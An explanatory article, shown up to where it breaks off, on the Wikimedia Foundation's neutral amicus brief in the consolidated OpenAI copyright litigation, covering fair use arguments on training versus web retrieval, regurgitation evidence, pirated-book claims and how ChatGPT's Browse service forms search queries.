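# The Wikimedia Foundation's brief in the OpenAI copyright case: model training and web retrieval

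## The lawsuit and the Wikimedia Foundation's brief

*In re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* is a group of lawsuits in which newspapers, digital publishers and book authors accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and partner, of copying their work without permission. Judge Sidney H. Stein hears the suits together in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan. On 29 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that runs Wikipedia, asked him to accept a brief, or written argument, although it is not a party to the case.

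The Foundation distinguishes between two ways OpenAI uses other people's text. The first is training, in which a developer adjusts a language model's internal numbers using very large amounts of text before anyone uses the model. The second is retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the chatbot searches the web when a user asks a question and copies passages into the model's prompt, and the model builds its reply from them. The Foundation argues that training is likely fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, and that retrieval likely is not.

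### Who is suing, and over what

The Authors Guild, an advocacy organisation for writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, claiming that the company had trained its language models on authors' copyrighted works. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that a dozen similar cases were brought together before Judge Stein in April 2025. Some had begun in New York and others in northern California, according to the law firm Banner Witcoff. They were joined through multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which one judge handles the pretrial work for federal lawsuits that raise common questions. Newspapers are still suing. USA Today sued OpenAI this autumn, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, reports that a Mississippi newspaper company's suit has been conditionally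 transferred to Judge Stein.

The plaintiffs fall into two groups. The book authors, including George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, want to sue as a class, meaning that a few named authors would represent many others. A judge has to certify a class before the case can proceed that way, and no judge had certified this one when *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) described the parties on 20 November.

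The news plaintiffs are the other camp, and their claims cover retrieval as well as training. PPC Land, a trade news site for the marketing industry, lists five of them:

- The New York Times Company.
- The Daily News group, which publishes the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Denver Post and five other papers.
- Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET, IGN and PCMag, which joined the fight in April 2025.
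- The Center for Investigative Reporting, which operates Mother Jones and Reveal.
- The Intercept.

By OpenAI's count, these five plaintiffs assert rights in more than 10.8 million works. The Times alone asserts rights in 6,030,928 articles, the oldest from 1928. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' own experts trace only 6.3 million of the works to training, and it argues that there is no evidence the rest were copied.

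The plaintiffs' main claim is copyright infringement. They also invoke a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids the intentional removal of copyright management information, such as the copyright notice on an article. OpenAI replies that its software strips web pages down to usable text and that any lost notice is a side effect. According to OpenAI's chronology of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, Judge Stein dismissed some of the Times's or Ziff Davis's claims in orders of April 2025, December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the remaining dispute is about fair use.

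### The four fair use factors

Under the fair use defence (17 U.S.C. § 107), a person who has copied a protected work may avoid liability by showing that the copying was fair. The news plaintiffs stress that OpenAI and Microsoft bear that burden. A court considers four factors in deciding whether copying was fair.

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** A critic who quotes a paragraph of a novel in order to find fault with it has a better case than a shop that prints the paragraph on mugs. Judges often ask whether the use is "transformative", that is, whether it gives the borrowed material a new purpose or meaning.
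2. **The nature of the copied work.** Copyright protects expression and leaves facts free, so a table of results gets less protection than a short story. OpenAI makes this point about some of the Times's own material, including a set of sports results from 13 July 1941.
3. **The amount copied.** An essay that quotes two lines of a song takes less than a website that posts the full lyrics.
4. **The effect on the market for the work.** If someone puts a whole cookbook online for nothing, some people who would have bought the book will not.

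No single factor is decisive, and the list is not exhaustive. Courts also weigh the factors separately for each use. A court could excuse a teacher who photocopies an article for a lesson but not a rival newspaper that reprints the same article. The Foundation's position depends on this, because the Foundation wants different answers about training and retrieval even though the copied page may be identical.

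The parties disagree most about the first and fourth factors. On the first, OpenAI cites two decisions by federal judges in California in June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which found the training of language models transformative. The Times denies that OpenAI's training was transformative. It also says, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI outputs competed with their products, and that Judge Stein should look to the Supreme Court and to the Second Circuit, the appeals court above him. (Axios has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which it discloses.)

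On the fourth factor, the plaintiffs want the court to count "market dilution", the crowding out of human writing by large volumes of machine-made text. In October Judge Stein struck one piece of evidence for that theory, a study suggesting that AI-generated books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI objected that the study's author had not disclosed a conflict over funding. Albanese (2026) notes in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion to strike.

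### The motions for summary judgment

All sides have asked Judge Stein to decide as much as he can without a trial. A judge may grant such a ruling, called a summary judgment, when no material fact is in genuine dispute. For example, if a bakery admits that it put a photographer's picture on its boxes and argues only that the law allowed it, a judge can decide the case from the written filings. If the bakery instead says that its own staff took the picture, a trial is needed to hear witnesses.

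OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs each filed for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, and the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs filed a separate motion for the book authors the same day. OpenAI wants rulings that fair use covers both training and Browse, its name in court papers for the service ChatGPT uses to retrieve web pages. It also argues that until publishers told its browsing program to stay out, their silence licensed the copies Browse made. Microsoft seeks judgment on every claim against it in the Times and Daily News complaints.

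The news plaintiffs ask for nearly the reverse. In a 92-page brief, they divide the defendants' conduct into five stages and seek a finding of liability at each. PPC Land names four of them: acquisition of the articles, training, "grounding" (the plaintiffs' term for retrieval) and outputs. The fifth is redacted. The plaintiffs also want Judge Stein to reject the fair use defence and to count statutory damages, which require no proof of actual loss, for each article instead of each newspaper issue. Because the case involves millions of articles, counting this way would greatly increase any damages.

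The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment now only on articles that closely match the defendants' copies. To qualify, 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share a run of sixteen words. Articles that don't meet both criteria would go to a jury.

In September, the news plaintiffs pressed their grounding and output claims against Microsoft alone, because they considered the same claims against OpenAI unripe while a motion for sanctions was pending. Judge Stein later gave them until 25 November to seek summary judgment on those claims against OpenAI, with OpenAI's opposition due on 11 December and any reply on 18 December. But OpenAI's own motion had already raised the issue of ChatGPT's retrieval by asking him to declare Browse fair use.

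The two sides answered each other's motions on 23 October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a 37-page brief in which OpenAI defends training as transformative and cites its expert's count of 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argued in a 76-page reply to the defendants that neither training nor RAG on their articles is fair use, and that they had given no implied licence. The last briefs on the September motions were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow. Axios expected a decision within months on whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027.

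The law professor Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that a ruling on training would be the first in the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on the claims of news publishers. That helps to explain why so many outsiders wanted to submit briefs.

### The Foundation's motion

Someone who is not a party to an American court case can ask to file a written argument called an amicus brief, from *amicus curiae*, Latin for "friend of the court". The American Library Association, for example, joined a brief supporting OpenAI because a ruling on fair use could also affect libraries. An amicus brief is advocacy, which the judge may find persuasive or ignore, and it adds no evidence about what OpenAI did.

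The Justice Department made a related kind of filing at the start of September, a statement backing OpenAI on training. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) explains that even a brief from the federal government has advisory rather than legal weight. The news plaintiffs asked Judge Stein to give the statement little weight.

*Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest press account of the Foundation's filing. The motion is a three-page letter to Judge Stein dated 29 October (ECF No. 2361), with the proposed brief attached. Rhett O. Millsaps II, of the New York firm Lex Lumina, wrote the letter for the Foundation. He signed the brief with three of its in-house lawyers, general counsel Stephen LaPorte, Jacob Rogers and Aly Marino. The brief is written "in support of neither party" and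 has 5,831 words, just under the 6,000 that Judge Stein had allowed. His order of 7 August, which he modified in September, also required outsiders to seek his permission by motion. The Foundation gives this in the letter as its reason for not asking the parties for their consent. It also states that no party wrote any of the brief and that nobody else paid for it.

The Foundation gives the judge three reasons to consider its brief. First, it can explain how a fair use ruling would affect the open-knowledge movement, whose members share work under Creative Commons licences, standard terms that let anyone reuse a text on stated conditions. Second, it has built machine-learning tools for years, and it says this experience gives it "a different and more balanced approach to fair use" than either side's. Third, it says that neither party explores in depth how retrieval disturbs "the flow of information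 between human authors and audiences", and it cites a 2015 decision, *U.S. v. Yaroshenko*, on the value of a fresh perspective that the parties have not supplied.

Rijo questions the last reason, and the parties' filings support him. OpenAI gave Browse its own section in the September motion, and the publishers made grounding one of their five stages. The publishers also complained that the defendants had built products to answer questions that readers used to bring to news sites, which is close to the Foundation's concern. The first reason is stronger, because none of the news plaintiffs represents a site whose volunteers give their text away on condition that others credit it. A ruling about retrieval could decide whether that condition applies to chatbots.

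The Foundation announced the filing on 30 October, with statements from LaPorte and its chief executive, Bernadette Meehan. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes LaPorte's warning that a ruling that does not apply fair use carefully could "threaten the sustainability of free knowledge" and hold back open-source technology.

### Scraping, training and retrieval

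Rijo's account divides the Foundation's position by the act of copying.

The Foundation argues that scraping, the copying of web pages by automated programs, should not count as a copyright "use". The news plaintiffs, by contrast, want to hold OpenAI liable for acquiring their articles, whatever the company did with them afterwards. If Judge Stein agreed with the Foundation, the publishers' claim over the first of their five stages could fail before he reached the four fair use factors.

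On training, the Foundation sides with OpenAI and Microsoft: training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use.

The brief sides with the publishers on retrieval. It argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers was likely not fair use, and that a company doing this should therefore follow each page's licence. Wikipedia's licence requires reusers to credit the source and release adapted material under the same open licence.

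The last two claims both use the word "likely", which leaves room for a particular act of training to fail the test or a particular act of retrieval to pass it. Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) reports the position with less qualification, saying that training should count as fair use and that chatbots should need permission to reproduce protected material. Rijo's version is more cautious and follows the court papers more closely.

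The Foundation has practical interests on both sides of this distinction. Folha reports that language models can help Wikipedia's volunteers spot vandalism, detect copyright violations and find articles that need work. A ruling against training could restrict the development of such tools. But Wikipedia has also become one of the main sources of training data, and fewer people may visit it because of chatbots. The Foundation also complains that services such as ChatGPT reproduce text under Creative Commons licences without necessarily giving the credit that the licences require. The Foundation therefore has a stake in the case even though it filed its brief "in support of neither party", but this doesn't make its legal argument wrong.

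### Permission to file

When Rijo wrote on 2 November, Judge Stein had not yet accepted the brief. The Foundation had acknowledged in its motion that a trial judge has "broad discretion" over whether to accept one. Hendrix reports that Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. Hendrix's survey of these briefs lists the Foundation's, docket number 2361, among those that support neither party.

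Judge Stein allowed the brief to be filed, so he may consult it, but he doesn't have to address it in his ruling. His permission doesn't imply that he agrees with its argument, since he allowed briefs supporting both sides (29 for the plaintiffs and 19 for the defendants, by Kang's count).

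## Collecting pages and training a model on them

OpenAI copied the same texts several times while building a language model. Its opponents want Judge Stein to examine some of those copies separately, while OpenAI treats them all as steps towards one purpose. The two sides also disagree about how much of a text remains in the model.

### From web page to dataset

The copying begins with a crawler, a program that requests web pages as a browser does and saves the files it receives. The company that trains the model need not own the crawler. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news cases, the company used a filtered version of an index of billions of web pages that the non-profit Common Crawl makes public. OpenAI also built its own datasets from many other websites. Both sources included news articles.

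A saved web page contains the article along with thousands of lines of code, layout instructions and hidden fields that readers don't see. OpenAI runs scripts that keep the block of ordinary language and discard the rest. The scripts may also remove a byline or copyright notice, and the publishers base their claim over copyright management information on that removal.

OpenAI then removes duplicate passages, turns the text into tokens (numbers that stand for words or parts of words) and cuts it into excerpts. Training a useful model requires hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words, according to OpenAI's separate brief in the book authors' case, also titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

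The book authors write in Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that nobody disputes that OpenAI made copies when it assembled and processed its datasets, and copied the datasets again during training.

### How training adjusts the model

A language model predicts the next word of a text. It does this with up to trillions of parameters, numbers that work like the coefficients in a very long equation and that start out random. Pretraining, the main stage of training, repeats a short cycle, which OpenAI illustrates with a phrase about wine:

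1. The training program picks an excerpt at random, such as "drink red wine with".
2. The model calculates a probability for each word that might come next. It might give "chicken" 35 percent and "beef" 20 percent.
3. The program compares these predictions with the word that actually follows in the excerpt.
4. It adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the correct word would get a higher probability another time.

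Engineers usually measure the error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. If the excerpt continues with "beef", the error is −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. If later adjustments raise the probability of "beef" to 50 percent, the error falls to about 0.69, and it would reach zero only at 100 percent.

OpenAI repeats the cycle millions of times with different excerpts. It also tests the model on text it has kept out of training. OpenAI calls the error on this unseen text its core metric, and offers this as evidence that it wants the model to learn general patterns of language. After pretraining, the company trains the model further to hold a conversation and to refuse some requests.

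The authors emphasise that training compares the model's predictions with the original text. At every step, the program adjusts the model to predict the exact word in that text, and the Class Plaintiffs quote an OpenAI presentation saying that this objective made the models "want to regurgitate" their training text. The two descriptions are compatible, because learning general patterns reduces the error across trillions of words and memorising a passage also reduces it.

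The case concerns seven models, from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-4o mini, released in 2024. OpenAI's current models are not part of it.

### What remains of a page in the finished model

A page remains in the finished model only as a small contribution to parameters that billions of other pages also changed. The model contains no file that corresponds to the page.

Even so, a model can sometimes reproduce a passage. If the same words appear hundreds of times in the data, training can make each next word so probable that the model writes out the whole passage when someone supplies the opening. Researchers call the retention memorisation and the verbatim output regurgitation. The Gettysburg Address is an obvious candidate because thousands of texts quote it. OpenAI acknowledges that pretraining gives a model no way to distinguish a common idiom from a much-quoted passage of a novel still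 in copyright. Models may be unusually prone to memorising Wikipedia's text, because its licence allows other sites to republish it and the training data could include several copies of an article.

OpenAI describes several safeguards. It has removed repeated passages from its training data since 2019, and it avoids reusing an excerpt until training has gone through the whole dataset. It trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also screens their output with a Bloom filter, a compact index for checking quickly whether a sequence of words is probably on a list. The list covers only part of the training data, mainly sequences that OpenAI's tests had shown its models were prone to repeat verbatim.

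The authors say that, besides retaining the occasional passage, a model encodes an author's syntax, sentence structure and choice and order of words during training, which is why it can write prose that competes with theirs. OpenAI answers that these are patterns of language, and that nobody owns language, grammar or style. The authors' point is easiest to prove where a model can produce a recognisable passage, so both sides hired experts to look for such passages.

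### How often the models regurgitate

The figures below come from OpenAI's two briefs, and OpenAI chose how to present them.

| Test | Who ran it | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles in real ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's expert | 20 million chat logs | 24 verbatim instances (0.00012%) |
| The same question, in separate analyses | News plaintiffs' experts | Several analyses | Rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
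| Prompts about randomly chosen articles | OpenAI's expert | 710 works, over 68,000 outputs | No instances |
| Adversarial prompts, designed to draw articles out | OpenAI's expert | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | On average 2.3% of the text |
| Forced extraction of news articles | Experts for the Times, Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of those plaintiffs' works; on average under 4.4% of each targeted work in that subset |
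| Books in real ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's expert | 20 million chat logs | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim instances |
| The same question | Book authors | 108 million chat logs | 31 instances |
| Forced extraction of books | Authors' expert | Over 5.3 million prompts | Some text in 0.53% of attempts; longest passage 1,899 words |

Regurgitation in real conversations is rare. The plaintiffs' experts found rates similar to or lower than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's choice of method can't explain the result. The regurgitated passages were also short. The longest passages the OpenAI brief reports from the news plaintiffs' analyses were 29 and 43 words, and only two of the 14 book passages exceeded 32 words.

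A percentage of all chats can mislead because most chats have nothing to do with a particular news article. The rate among people who ask about one could be much higher. The test on 710 articles addresses this problem, and its result of zero is stronger evidence for OpenAI than the chat logs are. The number of chats also matters, because at a rate of 24 instances in 20 million chats, a billion chats would contain about 1,200.

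The forced tests measure what someone can get out of a model with determined effort. The authors' expert mostly gave the models a passage from a book and told them to continue it word for word. The news plaintiffs' experts used non-public models and settings that ChatGPT doesn't offer. OpenAI replies that no ordinary user would go to this trouble, and that the longest book passage, from *A Game of Thrones*, is available in the free Kindle sample. This is a good answer to the charge that ChatGPT replaces the book, but a weaker one to the charge that the models retain protected text. The Times alone asserts rights in about six million articles, so even a share below 2.6 percent could mean the models hold fragments of more than 100,000 of them.

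Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, favours OpenAI's approach to the evidence. He argues that a court should judge whether training is transformative by what the models produce under realistic conditions.

The publishers allege in their complaints that ChatGPT repeats articles verbatim or summarises them closely. The Class Plaintiffs argue that the models reproduce protected material for users, although most of the supporting passage is redacted in the public version of their brief. Their case against training does not depend on verbatim output being common, because they object to the copying that training required and to the new books that the trained models can write.

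A ruling that training is fair use would not excuse every output. OpenAI itself says that a claim over a particular regurgitated passage would need a separate analysis.

### Whether scraping is a "use"

Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation does not consider scraping a copyright "use" at all. If that is right, one part of the dispute would be resolved before training begins.

On an ordinary reading of the Copyright Act, copying a page is already a use, so whoever runs a crawler needs either permission or a defence. Section 106 gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work in copies, and a crawler that saves an article has reproduced it. Section 107, the fair use provision, expressly covers "use by reproduction in copies".

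The Foundation's rule would have some practical appeal because search engine operators, who have copied nearly every page on the public web for decades, would not have to justify each saved page. But the rule would also protect someone who copied a newspaper's entire archive for no defensible reason, at least until that person did something further with the copy. Fair use already lets a judge tell these cases apart by asking why the person made the copy.

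OpenAI argues for a similar result on training, but on narrower grounds. It accepts that acquiring material may involve copying, but argues that a court should judge the copy by its eventual purpose. Its main authority is *Authors Guild v. Google* (*Google Books*), a 2015 Second Circuit decision that Judge Stein has to follow. Google had scanned millions of books to build a search tool that showed users short snippets. The plaintiffs argued that scanning was only a mechanical conversion and transformed nothing. The appeals court considered the scanning together with the search tool and found fair use.

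The choice between the two arguments would matter if OpenAI lost on training. The copies made in collecting the pages would then lose their justification too under OpenAI's argument, but the publishers' claim over those copies would still fail under the Foundation's.

The publishers want acquisition alone to make OpenAI liable. The fullest legal argument for separating acquisition from training relies on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court ruled on the licensing of the portrait to a magazine without deciding whether Warhol's creation of it was fair. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have to justify each act of copying. However, hanging a portrait in a gallery and printing it in a magazine serve different purposes. Saving an article to train on it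 looks more like one step in a single activity, so the comparison helps the publishers less.

Common Crawl further complicates the publishers' claim. When OpenAI took an article from that index, another organisation's crawler had already copied it from the newspaper's site. OpenAI still copied the article when it downloaded the index, but downloading an index is a different act from scraping the site.

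### Pirated books and the *Bartz* ruling

The book authors have more damaging facts to use against OpenAI. In 2018 and again later, its employees downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that distributes pirated copies. The US Trade Representative had listed LibGen as a notorious market for piracy since 2017. OpenAI acknowledges using these books to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but says it used none of them for the later models in the case.

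According to the Class Plaintiffs, OpenAI called the two collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2" internally but "Books1" and "Books2" in its research paper on GPT-3. They say OpenAI deleted both in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns and has never deleted any other training dataset. OpenAI asked the court to strike the download claims from the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Judge Stein refused in October 2025 because the plaintiffs had already pleaded the underlying facts.

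Two federal judges in California had considered similar downloads in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the maker of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use but building a pirate library was not, as the headline of Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) puts it. Anthropic had kept pirated books in a general-purpose library in case they proved useful, and Alsup found no transformative purpose in that use. He also wrote, in a passage the authors now quote, that piracy of books available for purchase is "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the copier trains on them immediately and then discards them. Anthropic later settled the class action for $1.5 billion.

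Judge Vince Chhabria took the other view two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over the training of its Llama models, and Meta had also downloaded books from LibGen. Chhabria held that he had to consider the downloading in light of its ultimate purpose, which was training. He found the training transformative, so he considered the downloading transformative too.

OpenAI says its conduct resembles Meta's because it downloaded the books only to train models and kept no general-purpose library. It argues that Alsup's broader remark was wrong and unnecessary to his decision. The authors reply that OpenAI put the books to several other uses, but the details are hidden in the public version of their brief.

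Those details could be decisive, because Judge Stein must also follow *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 decision of the Second Circuit. Scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for their own files, and the court held that the company's research did not by itself excuse the copying. The scientists kept the copies to read, as subscribers did, whereas Google scanned books to make them searchable. *Google Books* is the closer precedent if OpenAI's employees used the LibGen files only to train models, but *Texaco* is closer if they kept a collection for other purposes.

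*Bartz* helps the news publishers less. Alsup was concerned with books that Anthropic could have bought but took from a pirate site. A crawler that visits a newspaper's own website gets the article from the publisher, which loses no sale if the article is free to read. Paywalled articles are closer to the books in *Bartz*.

Sag takes a position between the two California rulings. He argues that acquiring works from "unsavory sources" is not a distinct use and belongs under the fourth factor, the effect on the market, where he says lawful access may be relevant in some circumstances. A judge who adopted this approach could count a pirated download against OpenAI while leaving open whether a later purpose could justify it. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, would give piracy more weight. It argues in its amicus brief that knowingly using pirated material should weigh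 heavily against fair use.

The authors also argue that piracy harmed the market beyond their own lost sales, because AI companies' demand for data revived dying pirate libraries. OpenAI answers that it might have borrowed the books or bought them second-hand, and that one lost sale of each title is too little to matter under the fourth factor.

### Training under the first three factors

The first factor, the purpose of the use, is OpenAI's strongest. OpenAI says it used work that novelists and reporters wrote for readers to extract statistical patterns for software that can write about almost anything. Both California judges found training highly transformative, and Alsup called it "quintessentially" so.

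The authors have two replies. One is that OpenAI built its models to replace them. Neither California judge found such a purpose on the evidence before him. The authors cite Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing. In 2025 he posted that his "research mission" was for GPT models to finish *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the series by George R.R. Martin, one of the plaintiffs. Chhabria had written in a footnote that the first factor would favour authors if a company designed its model to create works that compete with theirs. Gogineni's posts are awkward for OpenAI, but they may be one employee's jokes, and the models also have other purposes, since millions of people use them for code and correspondence.

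The authors also reply that OpenAI did not need these particular books. *Warhol* requires a copier to justify the borrowing, and the authors say OpenAI admits that it could have built a working model without *A Game of Thrones*. They cite Judge Stein's own 2001 decision in *Byrne v. British Broadcasting Corporation*, a case about the BBC's use of a song in a programme on Irish politics. He wrote that it would count against the BBC if equally informative, non-infringing alternatives existed.

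OpenAI answers with Judge Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz* that if training needs an enormous number of works, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using any other. The disagreement is over whether OpenAI must justify its use of each book or of the collection as a whole. *Google Books* doesn't fully settle this, because Google had to scan a particular book to make that book searchable, while OpenAI can't claim the same need for any single novel.

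According to OpenAI, the news publishers argue that training isn't transformative because the models can generate news. OpenAI replies that nobody owns the facts in a news report, and cites a 2025 opinion in which Judge Stein held that works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas.

The second factor favours OpenAI more against the newspapers than against the novelists. Some of the works in the news cases, such as a list of Colorado snow totals, are hardly expressive, whereas novels are at the centre of what copyright protects. OpenAI adds that it wanted only the unprotected patterns in either kind of text. The Second Circuit has said that this factor rarely plays a significant role.

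OpenAI copied whole works, which would ordinarily count against it under the third fair use factor. But the court in *Google Books* focused on how much of a work the public could see. Experts in that case could piece together 16 percent of a book from snippets. In the successful forced tests, the news plaintiffs' experts extracted an average of less than 4.4 percent of an article. Both California judges accepted that training could require entire books.

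### Market harm and the dilution theory

The fourth fair use factor would be easy to decide if ChatGPT reproduced complete novels. Because it doesn't, the authors rely mainly on market dilution, which they say can harm them even if machine-written books copy nothing from theirs.

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about this theory. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. In his view, copyright encourages new works and doesn't shield authors from competition. Chhabria thought that a romance novel written by a model still substitutes for one written by a person when a reader buys it instead, and that this effect could defeat fair use in many cases.

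Meta won anyway. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Chhabria considered Meta's use so transformative that the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and the record contained no evidence of such harm. According to the law firm Fenwick's comparison of the rulings, *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, he showed other authors how to pursue the theory in later suits.

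The authors suing OpenAI have followed it, citing internal predictions of displacement, figures on machine-written books and research that found a "depressive effect" on sales of human-written ones. Judge Stein has since struck one study of this kind, which weakens their evidence of market harm, the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked.

OpenAI argues that the law doesn't recognise dilution. *Google Books* didn't count sales lost because a snippet supplied a fact, since copyright doesn't protect facts, and OpenAI says the same must apply to sales lost to new books that copy no protected expression. It also denies that the harm exists. Its economist, Gregory Leonard, compared sales of more than 100 of the plaintiffs' books with sales of books that OpenAI had not used in training, and found no statistically significant difference.

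Leonard's comparison left out some of the plaintiffs' books, partly because they hadn't sold enough copies. Chhabria doubted that machine-written books would draw many readers away from famous authors, so a study of successful books by well-known writers may miss the writers whom dilution would hurt most. OpenAI says the plaintiffs offer no comparable sales analysis. The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI carries the burden of proof and that a court may draw logical inferences about what would happen if everyone copied this way.

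Sag considers individual copyrights a poor tool for addressing a speculative, collective harm such as dilution. He allows, however, that a model's output might sometimes indirectly replace an author's expression in a way that counts.

The newspapers' version of market harm is different, because a news story loses much of its value within days. Their experts say ChatGPT substitutes for news by satisfying people's demand for information. OpenAI points out that more than 95 percent of the Times articles in the case appeared before the company existed, and two-thirds before 1981. It is hard to see how training a model on a 1970s article reduces demand for tomorrow's newspaper. The complaint is stronger against a chatbot that uses retrieval to look up today's news.

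Publishers also claim that they lose licence fees. The Copyright Alliance lists agreements that show a market for AI licences, including OpenAI's with the Associated Press and Amazon's with the Times. OpenAI calls the argument circular because a company doesn't need a licence for fair use, so its failure to buy one can't prove that the use was unfair. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the claim in cases about books. But the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees in *Texaco*, where a market for licences existed, so Judge Stein may have to decide whether training is transformative before he can decide whether the fees matter.

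### Later rulings on training

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against an AI developer. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, pairing legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. The contractor's writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for a three-judge panel that the headnotes were protected and that Ross's use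 of them was not fair. She stressed that Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the material for a very similar purpose.

The decision doesn't bind Judge Stein, and unlike ChatGPT, Ross's product generated no new text. It returned only passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy. Ross's customers therefore never received a headnote, but the company still lost, which is a problem for OpenAI's argument that training is fair as long as protected text stays out of the answers. OpenAI can respond that Ross wanted to replace one product, while ChatGPT serves many purposes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling as a disservice to fair use and contends that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

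The California cases continue too. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing divergent rulings. Another judge seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence at an October 2026 hearing in a dispute over song lyrics used to train Claude, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.

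The next ruling on books could come from *In re Mosaic*, in which authors accuse the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML of training on pirated copies from a collection called Books3. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Judge Charles Breyer let the suit proceed in April 2026. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) gives 18 December as the new date for the summary judgment hearing.

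## How ChatGPT fetches web pages to answer a question

A model contains no information about events after its training. OpenAI calls the date when a model's information stops its "knowledge cutoff". When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it could not report the previous day's news. OpenAI added Browse in early 2023 to get around this limit, and has also called the service Browse with Bing and ChatGPT Search.

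In its September motion, OpenAI explains Browse using the example question "when does MoMA open today", which refers to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The sections below describe how the service handles that question. Much of the account comes from OpenAI, which wrote it to win the case and redacted parts of the public version. The publishers emphasise different facts and say OpenAI has distorted the evidence.

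### From question to search query

ChatGPT first turns the question into a search query. It replaces "today" with the date and adds the city, so the query becomes "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026".

ChatGPT can take some of the added context from information it has stored about the user. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search* gives the example of a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants. If the user has switched on memory, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

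The query then goes to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, according to PPC Land's summary of the motion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that queries from business and education accounts reach Bing without account numbers, device identifiers or IP addresses. At this point, ChatGPT has not copied anything from a publisher.

### Search results and snippets

Bing returns links and snippets, which are short extracts from the pages. In the museum example, one snippet might give the day's hours from MoMA's website. ChatGPT uses the snippets to choose which pages to open.

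Microsoft and OpenAI have now both copied text from the page. Microsoft copied it earlier, when its crawler, bingbot, visited the page to build Bing's index, and OpenAI copied the snippet when it received the search results.

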